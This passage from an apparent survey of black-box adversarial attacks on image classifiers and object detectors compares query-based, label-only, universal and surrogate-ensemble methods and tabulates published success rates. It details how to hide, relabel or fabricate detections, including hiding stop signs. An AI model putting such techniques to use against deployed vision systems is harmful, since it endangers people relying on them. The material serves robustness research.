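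A search can run with any objective and still fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search on a smooth objective approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but the search can get stuck at such a point before the attack succeeds. The proof also doesn't account for the perturbation budget, and one of its assumptions does not directly hold for the squares used in the L∞ attack.

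### When only labels or final boxes are visible

Both kinds of search stall if small changes to the image leave the output the attacker sees unchanged. In the cat example, a classifier that returns only the top label returns "cat" for the original image and for nearly every slightly altered copy. The differences in the gradient estimate are then zero, and random search finds no improvement to keep.

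Ilyas and colleagues solved this by replacing the missing score with a measure of robustness to noise. They add random noise to many copies of the current image and query the model with each. If 30 of 50 noisy copies receive the label "truck", the substitute score is 0.6, and the attacker can try to raise it. If the model returns a ranked list of labels, the substitute also uses the target's rank. But each value takes 50 queries. In their targeted attacks, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 with all scores visible to 2.7 million with only the top label.

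Noisy copies don't help if none of them receives the target label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a picture of a truck and gradually blend in the cat photograph, keeping "truck" among the visible labels throughout. They do the same when the model returns only the scores of the top few classes, since the target's score would otherwise be missing at the start. An untargeted attacker who can see the top score has an easier task, because the true label's score is visible from the first query and the attacker can check whether each change lowers it.

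The feedback an attack uses and its search method are separate choices. *Blacklight* (2020) tests its defence against query attacks that use scores and others that use only labels, and both groups include methods with and without gradient estimation.

For detectors, most of the missing information is about candidate boxes. In the example with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, only the 0.9 box appears in the output. If a random change lowers the second box from 0.6 to 0.4 but leaves the first at 0.9, the output stays the same and the search discards a useful step. If another change lowers only the first box, to 0.5, NMS keeps the second box instead and the output shows 0.6.

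Liang and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the search. Their attack perturbs several whole rectangles per query, so that each rectangle affects neighbouring candidates together. It also concentrates on areas likely to contain objects, because white-box perturbations had been strongest along objects' contours and at a few critical points.

Fabrication is harder to guide, for the same reason as the latency attacks described earlier. The pseudocode's "fabrication" objective would stay at zero until the attack had created a box. Until then, an attacker can use many random trials, a surrogate model or a separate measure of which pixels matter.

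Navaratnarajah and colleagues took the last approach for detectors that return only labels and boxes. They cover parts of the image and check whether the detector still finds the object. From the results, they rank the pixels and find a minimal set that is enough to produce the detection when everything else is masked. Their attack, BlackCAtt, then perturbs pixels from this set, checks for each of the three goals whether the output has changed as desired, and looks for a smaller perturbation that still works. The pixel map takes about 2,125 queries per image, but an attacker can reuse it for all three goals. In 62% of cases, part of the minimal set lay outside the object's box, so an attacker can sometimes remove a detection without touching the object.

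### One objective for many images

An attacker optimises a universal perturbation on a sample of images. For n images x₁ to xₙ and a loss ℓ that is low when the attack succeeds, the objective is

(1/n) · [ℓ(x₁ + v) + … + ℓ(xₙ + v)], with v within the budget.

Any of the earlier objectives can serve as ℓ. With the vanishing objective, v hides objects throughout the sample, and with a targeted one it pushes all the images towards the same label.

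A perturbation that gives a lower average loss does not always make the model fail on more images. Suppose three images have margins of 0.2 each. One perturbation changes them to −5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another changes them to −0.1 each. The first has a lower average margin (−1.6, compared with −0.1) but fools the model on only one image, while the second fools it on all three. The attacker can avoid this problem by counting every margin below zero as zero, so that lowering an image's margin further after its label has changed does not reduce the loss.

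The 2016 paper *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* uses another method to raise the fooling rate. Its algorithm goes through the sample one image at a time, skipping images on which the current v already fools the model. For each remaining image, it computes the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the budget. It stops when the fooling rate on the sample reaches a chosen level. Computing v requires gradients, but v also works as a transfer attack.

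Computing a universal perturbation by queries alone takes many queries, because each evaluation of the objective requires one query per image. With 100 images and 1,000 rounds, the search in the pseudocode would need about 100,000 queries. Applying the finished perturbation to a new image requires no further queries.

### Why one perturbation can work on many images

Small universal perturbations are surprising because we would expect each image to need its own. The 2016 paper explains them geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, separated by decision boundaries. The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label meets the nearest boundary at a right angle. If the directions of these perturbations were unrelated across images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that changes the label.

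To check this, the 2016 paper collected these shortest perturbations for many images and found that most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space, so a limited number of basic patterns could describe them. A random combination of the first 100 patterns changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. The paper's algorithm reached 85%, so a shared subspace explains only part of the effect.

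In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) formalized this idea in two theorems. Both use units in which every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary.

The first theorem assumes that the boundaries near the images are flat. If the shortest perturbations all lie in a subspace of m dimensions, there is a vector v of length at most √(e·m)/δ such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. A linear classifier with L classes has m = L − 1. With three classes (cat, dog and truck) and a fraction of 80%, δ is 0.2 and the bound is √(2e)/0.2, or about 11.7. Random noise would need a length of the order of √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

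Allowing the perturbation to be either added or subtracted weakens this result considerably. In a linear classifier with only cats and dogs, a vector that pushes cats across the boundary pushes dogs further into their own region. A fixed perturbation can therefore fool the classifier on only half of the images if the classes are balanced. For deep networks, the subspace also usually has more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound too large to explain the small perturbations researchers find.

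The second theorem allows the boundaries to curve. Moving an image parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends around the image, moving far enough sideways in either direction does. A fixed vector can therefore fool the model on both cats and dogs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundaries near almost all images curve this way along most directions, with curvature at least κ. A fixed vector of length at most √(2·log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ then changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images, where β allows for directions without the required curvature. With κ = 0.25, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, this upper limit is about 3.

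They tested the assumption on LeNet with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They used 100 images to compute the directions with the strongest shared curvature. Random perturbations from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well. Perturbations built from the flat model did worse. This is good evidence for curvature in LeNet, though the network is tiny by current standards.

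*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found largely linear decision boundaries in a network for handwritten digits, but the linearity did not hold in networks trained on adversarial examples. Its evidence for a small shared subspace was mixed. The linear boundaries do not necessarily contradict the curvature account, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that boundaries were nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

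A rival account is that the network in effect treats a universal perturbation as the main content and the photograph as background noise. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describe an experiment by a team led by another researcher named Zhang, who was not involved in LPIPS. The team compared a classifier's scores for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two together. For universal perturbations, the combined scores correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and only weakly with those for the image. Perturbations made for a single image did not dominate in this way.

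This account fits the 2016 paper's finding that a universal perturbation moved most images to a few "dominant" labels. The paper suggested that these labels may occupy large regions of the image space. The two explanations could both be correct, since the paper's describes the shape of the boundaries and this one describes the patterns the network responds to. The explanation based on patterns better explains why images of different things end up with the same label.

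The two surveys also discuss work by Jetley and colleagues, who found that a classifier's accuracy and its vulnerability are closely linked. On that view, universal perturbations exploit the same directions that the classifier needs to recognise objects, so removing the vulnerability would reduce accuracy.

### Which comparisons of difficulty are proved

Some comparisons follow directly from the definitions. They concern the best possible perturbation for a fixed model and budget:

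- A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, because reaching a chosen wrong label also counts as reaching any wrong label. The same applies to a detector if every vanished, false or mislabelled object counts as an untargeted success.
- Hiding an object never becomes easier when the detector has more candidates on it, provided the existing candidates stay the same. Fabrication never becomes harder with more background candidates.
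- A universal perturbation cannot beat the best separate perturbations for each image, because an attacker could always use the universal one on every image.

Targeted misclassification is at least as hard as untargeted misclassification, but it is not always harder, so Ilyas and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they call it "strictly harder". The two attacks need the same perturbation if the chosen label is the nearest wrong one, as "dog" is for the cat photograph, and they are always identical when there are only two classes.

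These results don't determine how many queries a particular attack will need. A search may miss the best perturbation, so a targeted attack can beat an untargeted one in an experiment. Li and Shafto measured whether an attack on a detector disrupted one selected object by perturbing another part of the image. They expected targeted attacks to do better because an untargeted attack would spread its effort over all objects. In their white-box tests, targeted attacks had a clear advantage only on YOLOv3.

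Fabrication should be easier than vanishing, but this isn't guaranteed. The "any candidate" condition gives the attacker more ways to succeed, but background candidates may start with scores of 0.001 and respond very little to a perturbation. Vanishing may be easier than expected if the three candidates on a pedestrian all depend on the same few pixels, because their scores may then fall together. Fabrication also loses much of its advantage if the attacker needs a particular class in a particular place.

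There is also no proof that vanishing is easier than mislabelling, or the reverse. To relabel a pedestrian as a car, the attacker must push every "pedestrian" score on the object below the threshold while keeping at least one "car" score above it. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker must push every class score below the threshold, so neither condition implies the other. Li and Shafto expected vanishing to be easier because the background class covers everything without a label and so should occupy a large part of the image space. Vanishing succeeded more often on all five of their detectors. They also expected one-stage detectors to be easier to attack than two-stage ones, because two-stage detectors have more loss terms to change at once, but the one-stage RetinaNet was about as resistant as the two-stage models.

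## Any wrong answer or a chosen one in experiments on classifiers

Getting a chosen wrong label is never easier than getting any wrong label, but the definitions don't determine how much harder it is. The most useful experiments run the same attack with both goals. Most of the query experiments below date from 2018 to 2020 and use Inception v3 and ResNet-50, which are now old, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

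### When the attacker sees the scores

A common test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with several rivals on Inception v3 under these conditions. For the targeted attacks, they chose a random wrong label as the target for each image. Ilyas and colleagues ran their gradient-estimation attack, NES, only as a targeted attack, but *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) later ran it untargeted on the same classifier.

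| Attack | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 24 | 100% | 2,859 | 119 |
| Bandits | 96.6% | 218 | 92.5% | 18,053 | 83 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 95 | 98.9% | 5,481 | 58 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 237 | 100% | 5,116 | 22 |
| DFO-CMA | 99.2% | 259 | 100% | 4,692 | 18 |
| NES | 80.3% | 900 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 13 |

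The success rates of untargeted and targeted attacks are not comparable, because untargeted attacks had at most 10,000 queries per image and targeted ones 100,000. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million, which is probably why NES appears to succeed more often at the harder, targeted task.

The medians are more informative, and every attack needed many more queries to reach a chosen label. But the ratio of targeted to untargeted medians varies from 13 to 119, mostly because the untargeted medians differ so much. Many images need hardly any search when any wrong label will do. On another network, VGG-16-BN, Square Attack's starting stripes were often enough to fool the classifier, and its untargeted median was one query. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's first query fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images. Random stripes will rarely produce one particular label out of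 999, so a targeted attack seldom succeeds this early. Averages give less weight to the easy images, and Square Attack's average rose from 197 queries for untargeted attacks to 4,584 for targeted ones, a factor of 23.

Attacks designed for very few queries can fail completely when the goal changes from any wrong answer to a chosen one. Suya and colleagues tested an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the victim to choose each query. It worked well for untargeted attacks with up to 1,000 queries, but they could not get it to produce targeted examples within that limit.

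Andriushchenko and colleagues also had to change Square Attack's objective for targeted attacks. The obvious objective, reducing the gap between the highest non-target score and the target's score, used too many queries. They suspect this is because the class with the highest non-target score keeps changing. In the earlier cat example with "truck" as the target, one square might lower the cat score and raise the dog score, and the next might do the opposite, so the changes tend to cancel out. They therefore used the ordinary training loss on the target label, which takes all the scores into account. They also made the initial squares smaller. The two rows of results for Square Attack thus come from the same search method, with settings suited to each goal.

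With an L2 budget of 5, Square Attack succeeded on 92.9% of images in untargeted attacks but only 66.5% in targeted attacks, even though the limit was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 60,000 for targeted ones. The median number of queries was 385 for untargeted attacks and 15,946 for targeted ones.

### When the attacker sees only the label

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) tested a hard-label attack in untargeted and targeted forms, with the same number of queries for each. Like most hard-label attacks, it starts with a wrongly labelled image and moves it towards the original, so the test measured how close the image came. The table gives the median L2 distance after 20,000 queries, for a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and for ResNets on the other datasets.

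| Dataset | Classes | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.48 | 1.96 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 | 13 |

The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance increases with the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make the best comparison, because their images are the same size and the networks had the same design. Going from 10 classes to 100 halved the untargeted distance and increased the targeted one by more than a third. This makes sense geometrically, because with more classes a wrong one is more likely to be close to the image, but a randomly chosen one is likely to be farther away.

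On ImageNet, these distances mean that pixel values typically change by about 0.6 levels in untargeted attacks and 7 in targeted ones, on a scale of 0 to 255. Much of this gap is probably due to the search. *HopSkipJumpAttack* cites a distance of 0.96 for a targeted white-box attack on ImageNet, so much shorter targeted perturbations exist, although that result may come from a different network. The black-box attack was also still improving when it reached its limit of 25,000 queries.

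The attacks also started from different images. Untargeted attacks began with the original photograph blended with just enough random noise to change its label, while targeted ones began with a random photograph of the target class. *HopSkipJumpAttack* attributes part of the extra difficulty of targeted attacks to this, since a poor starting photograph can trap the search far from the best solution. The starting point can even make an untargeted attack end farther from the original than a targeted one. After 1,000 queries on MNIST, an older method called Boundary Attack had a median distance of 6.14 untargeted and 5.41 targeted. Any targeted solution also counts as an untargeted one, so the untargeted search had missed closer solutions.

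### Transferring a chosen label

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an early study of transfer attacks, found that targeted examples are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues note that this problem was greatest for models trained on large datasets such as ImageNet. The 2016 study improved targeted transfer by attacking several surrogates at once, but only 18% of its targeted examples worked on a commercial image service.

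Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, explain why targeted attacks succeed less often than untargeted ones. An untargeted perturbation can disrupt the features the victim model extracts from the image by pushing them in any direction, while a targeted one has to push them towards a particular class. For MIM, a well-known method, they cite untargeted success of up to 87.9% on some models and targeted success of about 20% at best.

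Suya and colleagues showed that some targeted attacks have low success rates because they are stopped too early. Researchers usually run untargeted transfer attacks for 10 steps on the surrogates. There is no standard number of steps for targeted attacks, though one of the few methods tested on them used 40. Suya and colleagues ran attacks for longer on 100 ImageNet images, using four surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. On the victim DenseNet-201, the targeted success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and that of SMIMI-FGSM rose from about 75% to about 85%.

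The surrogates gave the target label almost immediately, but success on the victim continued to rise with further steps, which can still increase the surrogates' confidence in that label. Changing the loss can also help. Suya and colleagues list *On Success and Simplicity*, a 2021 paper on targeted transfer by Zhao, Liu and Larson, among the attacks that do this. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) cites several later methods made specifically for targeted transfer.

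More steps do not always help. MIDI-FGSM's success rate fluctuated between 70% and 80% late in the run. In an untargeted attack on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. An attacker who can't query the victim has no reliable way to tell which step produced the best image. The success rate at the best step is therefore somewhat higher than a real attacker could expect.

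### Adding a few queries to the surrogates

Cai and colleagues combined transfer with a very small number of queries in an attack called BASES. It uses up to 20 surrogates, each with a weight, and works as follows:

1. Give all surrogates equal weight and compute a perturbation that lowers the weighted sum of their losses.
2. Send the altered image to the victim, and stop if the attack has succeeded.
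3. Otherwise choose one surrogate, compute one new image with its weight slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered, and query the victim with both.
4. Keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the victim, and continue with the next surrogate.

The search therefore covers only 20 numbers, whereas an attack on the pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image adjusts about 150,000 values. Cai and colleagues used 1,000 images to test BASES and four other surrogate-based attacks, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. They allowed BASES up to 50 queries per image and the other attacks up to 500. The table shows the success rate and average number of queries for each attack on VGG-19.

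| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 93.5% | 156 | almost 0% | – |
| ODS | 99.9% | 38 | 49.0% | 261 |
| GFCS | 100% | 14 | 89.1% | 101 |
| TREMBA | 99.7% | 2.4 | 89.2% | 92 |
| BASES | 99.8% | 1.2 | 95.9% | 3.0 |

Untargeted tests alone would have made all five methods look strong, but in the targeted tests P-RGF almost never succeeded and BASES nearly always did.

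Even the first query, a pure transfer attack, often produced the chosen label. On another victim, DenseNet-121, it succeeded on 75.5% of images, compared with over 94% for untargeted attacks. Adjusting the weights then raised targeted success to 99.4%. When Cai and colleagues instead ran Square Attack on the images where the first query had failed, with up to 500 queries each, total targeted success reached only 83.8%.

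These results depend on having good surrogates. The 20 surrogates included close relatives of the victims, such as VGG-13 and two larger DenseNets, and all the models were trained on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues also attacked six classifiers that returned only labels, using a sequence of images they had prepared against VGG-19. Targeted success was close to 100% on five of them. On the sixth, a large vision transformer (ViT-L-16), it rose from 18% on the first query to 63%. The surrogates included only one vision transformer, so the lower rate may reflect the choice of surrogates more than the robustness of transformers. BASES also shifts much of the work to the attacker's own computer, where preparing one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card.

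### Which wrong label the attacker chooses

Targeted attacks vary widely in difficulty. On ImageNet, the attacker might want a photograph of one breed of dog labelled as a similar breed, or as a truck. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by running BASES on 100 images with three kinds of target. The victim was DenseNet-121, whose confidence in the top label averaged 0.8 before the attack.

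| Target label | Average confidence before the attack | Success | Average queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Supplied with the dataset | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Least likely | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

When the target was the second most likely label, BASES almost always succeeded on its first query. An untargeted attack was about as easy, taking 1.2 queries on average in the larger test. Targeting the least likely label took about twice as many queries and sometimes failed. The differences are small because all three tasks are easy for BASES, and a weaker attack might well show larger ones.

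Ilyas and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* all chose targets at random. A random ImageNet target has a 1 in 999 chance of being the second most likely label, so their targeted results mostly cover labels to which the model assigned very low probability. These results probably overstate the difficulty for an attacker who wants one traffic sign mistaken for a similar one.

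Some attacks also restrict the choice of target class. TREMBA needs a separately trained image generator for each target class, so Cai and colleagues could test it only on the six classes that had trained generators. The other attacks in the comparison used the labels supplied with the dataset, so TREMBA's targeted result comes from a different set of tasks.

### How much of the gap comes from the goal itself

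The comparison by Cai and colleagues comes closest to changing only the goal, since each attack had the same images, budget and query limit for both goals. On all three victim models, all five attacks did worse when targeted. The goal itself therefore matters, but its effect ranges from more than 90 percentage points for P-RGF on VGG-19 to less than one for BASES on DenseNet-121.

The information available to the attacker can matter just as much. For targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report near-perfect success when the victim returns all scores, a little over 30% for their own attack, which used only the top score, and 20% for the best hard-label attack. When they gave Square Attack four surrogate models to find a starting image, its average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117. This 20-fold drop is close to the 23-fold difference between Square Attack's untargeted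 and targeted averages on Inception v3.

The gap in difficulty between targeted and untargeted attacks is likely to be wider on services that return less information. A service that returns only the top score still gives an untargeted attacker the score they need, but usually hides the target's score from a targeted attacker. In the targeted tests by Ilyas and colleagues, returning only the top label and its score raised the median number of queries from 11,550 to 49,624 and lowered the success rate from 99.2% to 93.6%.

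Unequal budgets can completely hide the extra difficulty of targeted attacks. On TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, Cai and colleagues report that NES succeeded in 88.5% of targeted attacks and 74.3% of untargeted ones against DenseNet-121. The targeted attacks had a larger budget, with an L2 limit of 4.6 compared with an L∞ limit of 8/255 for the untargeted ones. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, the L2 limit allows every pixel value to change by more than 10 levels out of 255, while the L∞ limit allows at most 8.

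## Removing, relabelling and adding objects in experiments on detectors

To compare the ways a detector can fail, researchers have to run the same attack with each goal under the same conditions. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did this with BlackCAtt, trying to remove detections, change their class and add new ones.

### The same attacks with three goals

The tests used COCO photographs in which the detector found exactly one object. Square Attack could alter pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 4 levels out of 255 across the image. Sparse-RS, another random search, could alter only 0.5% of the pixels, but by much larger amounts. Each attack ran for up to 3,500 rounds per image. The table compares the results on YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a real-time detector based on DETR.

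| Attack | Goal | Success on YOLOv11 | Average queries on YOLOv11 | Success on RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Remove | 27.7% | 274 | 8.1% |
| Square Attack | Change class | 5.4% | 840 | 2.5% |
| Square Attack | Add | 79.2% | 107 | 93.9% |
| Sparse-RS | Remove | 76.9% | 432 | 18.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Change class | 5.6% | 930 | under 2% |
| Sparse-RS | Add | 88.2% | 104 | 95.8% |

The query averages appear to cover successful attacks only. Square Attack failed to remove the object in 72% of the YOLOv11 images, and including up to 3,500 rounds for each failure would have raised the average far above 274.

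On both detectors, adding an object was easiest, removing one was harder, and changing an object's class was hardest. Adding was expected to be easy because any one background candidate is enough, but the order of removing and relabelling could only be found by experiment.

Sparse-RS removed far more objects than Square Attack, but it had a different budget and its changes were easier to see. Its average LPIPS on YOLOv11 was above 0.2 for every goal, compared with about 0.03 for Square Attack when relabelling or adding objects. Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA), which Liang and colleagues designed for detectors, had the same budget as Square Attack and did worse on all three goals. On YOLOv11, it removed 17.7% of detections, relabelled 0.2% and added an object in 55.6% of images.

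Navaratnarajah and colleagues call RT-DETR the most robust detector they tested, but its robustness depended on the type of failure. Square Attack removed fewer objects from RT-DETR than from YOLOv11, but it added false ones more often and needed only 19 queries on average to do so. RT-DETR probably lost fewer objects partly because it was more confident before the attack. About 84% of its detections had a confidence above 0.91, compared with 24% for YOLOv11, so the attacker usually had to lower the score much further. The comparison also used the smallest YOLOv11 model and a large RT-DETR model. The results therefore do not show that it is harder to make objects vanish from the output of transformer detectors in general.

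The order of difficulty was the same for images with several detections, but success rates were much lower. Against YOLOv11, Square Attack removed 4.4% of detections, changed the class of 0.6% and added objects in 17.3% of attempts. This smaller experiment used 200 images, but some of its success rates are as low as 0.1%, which is impossible with 200 attempts. Navaratnarajah and colleagues may have counted each detection as a separate attempt, so the rates may not be comparable with those for single-object images.

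The attacks could also remove objects without altering the whole picture. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues restricted Square Attack to the pixels that BlackCAtt had identified as sufficient for the detection, the share of altered pixels fell from about 99% to 7%, but the removal rate on YOLOv11 fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%.

### Why changing the class was hardest

Relabelling counted as a success if the object's class changed to any other. This untargeted goal is easy on classifiers, but on detectors it was harder than removing or adding objects.

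This is partly because one class has to fall below the threshold while another rises above it. Suppose the attacker tries to turn a car into a truck. If "car" falls too early, the box disappears and the attacker loses the confidence score that guides the search. If "truck" rises while "car" is still above the threshold, the detector reports both, which counts as adding an object.

In one published example, YOLO detected a car with a confidence of 0.54. After Navaratnarajah and colleagues changed some pixel values, it reported two trucks, with confidences of 0.35 and 0.31, and still reported the car at 0.27. They counted this as an added detection. When they instead shifted some pixels slightly, the detector reported only a truck, and they counted that as a changed class. Some of the "added" objects may therefore be second labels for real objects, which are less dangerous than a false pedestrian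 on an empty road.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the rates on RT-DETR may also be low because the loss function guided the search poorly towards a changed class. Their preliminary tests used no loss function, so they can help check this explanation. Each of the eight tests altered the important pixels once, either inside or outside the object's box, by blurring them, adding noise, shifting them or changing their values. The totals across all eight tests are as follows.

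| Detector | Detection removed | Class changed | New object added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 4,198 | 2,134 | 5,564 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64 | 114 | 1,986 |
| RT-DETR | 97 | 483 | 2,567 |

On RT-DETR, these unguided alterations changed the class five times as often as they removed the detection. Square Attack did the opposite on the same detector, removing 8.1% of detections and changing the class of 2.5%. This supports the idea that the loss function was responsible, although the two tests also altered different pixels by different amounts.

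The loss function probably widened the gap between removals and class changes on YOLOv11, but it cannot fully explain that gap, because removals were twice as common even without it. One version of BlackCAtt uses only labels and boxes, tries many perturbations and records which of the three failures each one causes. With an LPIPS limit of 0.05, it removed 32.7% of detections on YOLOv11 and changed the class of 21.8%, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio was about 5 for Square Attack and about 14 for Sparse-RS.

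### Relabelling and hiding with a few queries

An attack built for relabelling can do much better than 5%. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) introduced EBAD in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. It combines several surrogate detectors with a few queries to the victim detector. For each of 500 photographs with two to six objects, they picked one object at random and tried to make the detector assign it a class that it had not found anywhere in the picture.

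EBAD adapts BASES, the attack on classifiers that adjusts its surrogates' weights after each query, for use on detectors. Detectors' losses differ greatly in size. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an attack that added the two would mostly fool YOLOv3. EBAD therefore sets each surrogate's initial weight to the average loss divided by that surrogate's own loss. If the losses are 60 and 1, the average is 30.5 and the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total.

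The table shows how often the chosen label appeared on three victims, with an L∞ budget of 10/255, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as the two surrogates, and a limit of five queries.

| Weights of the surrogates | RetinaNet | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| Adjusted by queries only, as in BASES | 24.3% | 31.0% | 15.4% |
| Balanced only | 30.9% | 36.0% | 12.2% |
| Balanced, then adjusted by queries | 53.2% | 57.4% | 29.0% |

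With a budget of 30, the full method reached success rates of 78.9% on RetinaNet, 83.0% on FreeAnchor and 58.8% on DETR. Using five surrogates instead of two also raised success on DETR, from 29.0% to 53.2% with the smaller budget.

These figures exaggerate the contrast with Square Attack's 5.4%. EBAD had surrogates and used the victim's loss, which many black-box attackers cannot see. Its definition of success was also more lenient in one respect, because the chosen label had to appear on the object but the original label did not have to disappear. The case in which YOLO reported trucks as well as the car could therefore count as a success for EBAD if "truck" was the chosen class.

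Cai and colleagues also used BASES, which they developed, for a vanishing attack. They took 100 COCO photographs of stop signs and counted an attack as successful if the victim detector no longer detected the sign. The only feedback was the victim's confidence in "stop sign", which many detectors return to ordinary users. They allowed an L∞ budget of 16 and at most 50 queries per image.

| Surrogates | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
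|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81%, 8.5 queries | 86%, 8.0 queries | 74%, 8.5 queries |
| 3 | 100%, 3.9 queries | 99%, 2.8 queries | 95%, 5.4 queries |
| 5 | 100%, 2.0 queries | 99%, 2.1 queries | 99%, 2.1 queries |

The queries made a large difference with only two surrogates. On RetinaNet, the first image hid the sign in 27% of cases, and adjusting the weights raised this to 81%. With five surrogates, including DETR, the attack hid nearly every sign. The test covered only one class of object, so the rates may not apply to pedestrians or cars.

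These two sets of experiments allow a rough comparison of hiding with relabelling. Both attacked RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and, apart from EBAD's balancing step, adjusted the weights in the same way. Hiding succeeded in 81% of images with a budget of 16. Relabelling to a chosen class succeeded in 24.3% with a budget of 10 and 41.0% with a budget of 20. Relabelling was limited to only five queries and tested on different images, but the gap is large, and it fits Cai and colleagues' view that changing an object to a chosen class is harder than hiding it.

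EBAD also has a vanishing version, which the same paper compares with PRFA and another query attack, GARSDC. On the detector ATSS, mAP was 0.54 without an attack. EBAD reduced it to 0.00 with 10 queries and five surrogates, GARSDC to 0.04 with 1,837 queries, and PRFA to 0.20 with 3,500. PRFA and GARSDC did not specifically aim to hide objects, so the mAP figures overstate EBAD's advantage. The comparison still shows how many queries an attacker can save by having good surrogates.

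### False objects meant to slow a detector

Chen and colleagues tested a black-box latency attack, which uses false objects to slow a detector down. Because the output gives no sign of false objects that are close to appearing, they started with objects that the detector already reports and then made them harder for people to see:

1. Run detectors on public collections of photographs and store the objects they find. The attacker can use private models for this and reuse the stored objects for every later attack.
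2. Divide the target image into a grid and query the victim. Wherever it finds too few objects, paste in some of the stored ones.
3. Shrink the pasted changes towards the perturbation budget, removing pixels that don't affect the detections. If the number of objects drops too far, return to an earlier version or paste in something else.

Hard-label attacks on classifiers similarly work back from a successful image. The attacker also learns from a single query which parts of the grid need more work, so does not have to test each pasted object separately.

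Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 target images and six types of detector, including YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN and DETR. They report that it created false objects on a range of common models and cost less than one dollar per attack on average.

However, they counted false objects and did not measure the delay. They assumed that processing time rises in proportion to the number of objects, and left measuring it to other work because it depends on the device and the software that uses the detections. The assumption is reasonable for a detector that uses NMS but doubtful for DETR, which doesn't need NMS. False objects could still slow down any software that tracks each reported object.

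### Separate scores for finding and naming objects

The experiments so far defined success in different ways. The benchmark by Winter and colleagues instead applies the same measures to several attacks on the same detectors and images. Besides mAP, they report two:

- APloc is the average precision with all classes merged, so that only location matters.
- CSR (classification success ratio) is the share of all real objects that the detector both finds and names correctly.

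CSR depends partly on whether the detector locates objects, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of failures to locate them. A missed object cannot be named correctly, so it lowers CSR. To measure naming alone, one would have to divide by the number of objects found. CSR is still useful when read together with APloc.

Consider a scene with one pedestrian and one car, both of which the detector normally finds. Three attacks cause different failures:

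- The vanishing attack removes the pedestrian.
- The mislabelling attack turns the pedestrian into a bicycle.
- The fabrication attack adds a false pedestrian and a false car. The confidences are 0.95 for the false pedestrian, 0.90 for the real one, 0.85 for the false car and 0.80 for the real one.

| Attack | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vanishing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
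| Mislabelling | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fabrication | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All three attacks halve mAP. Under vanishing and mislabelling, AP is 0 for pedestrians and 1 for cars. Under fabrication, a false box ranks above the real one in each class, so AP is 0.5 for both. The attacks differ in the other two columns. Vanishing lowers both CSR and APloc, mislabelling lowers only CSR, and fabrication lowers only APloc.

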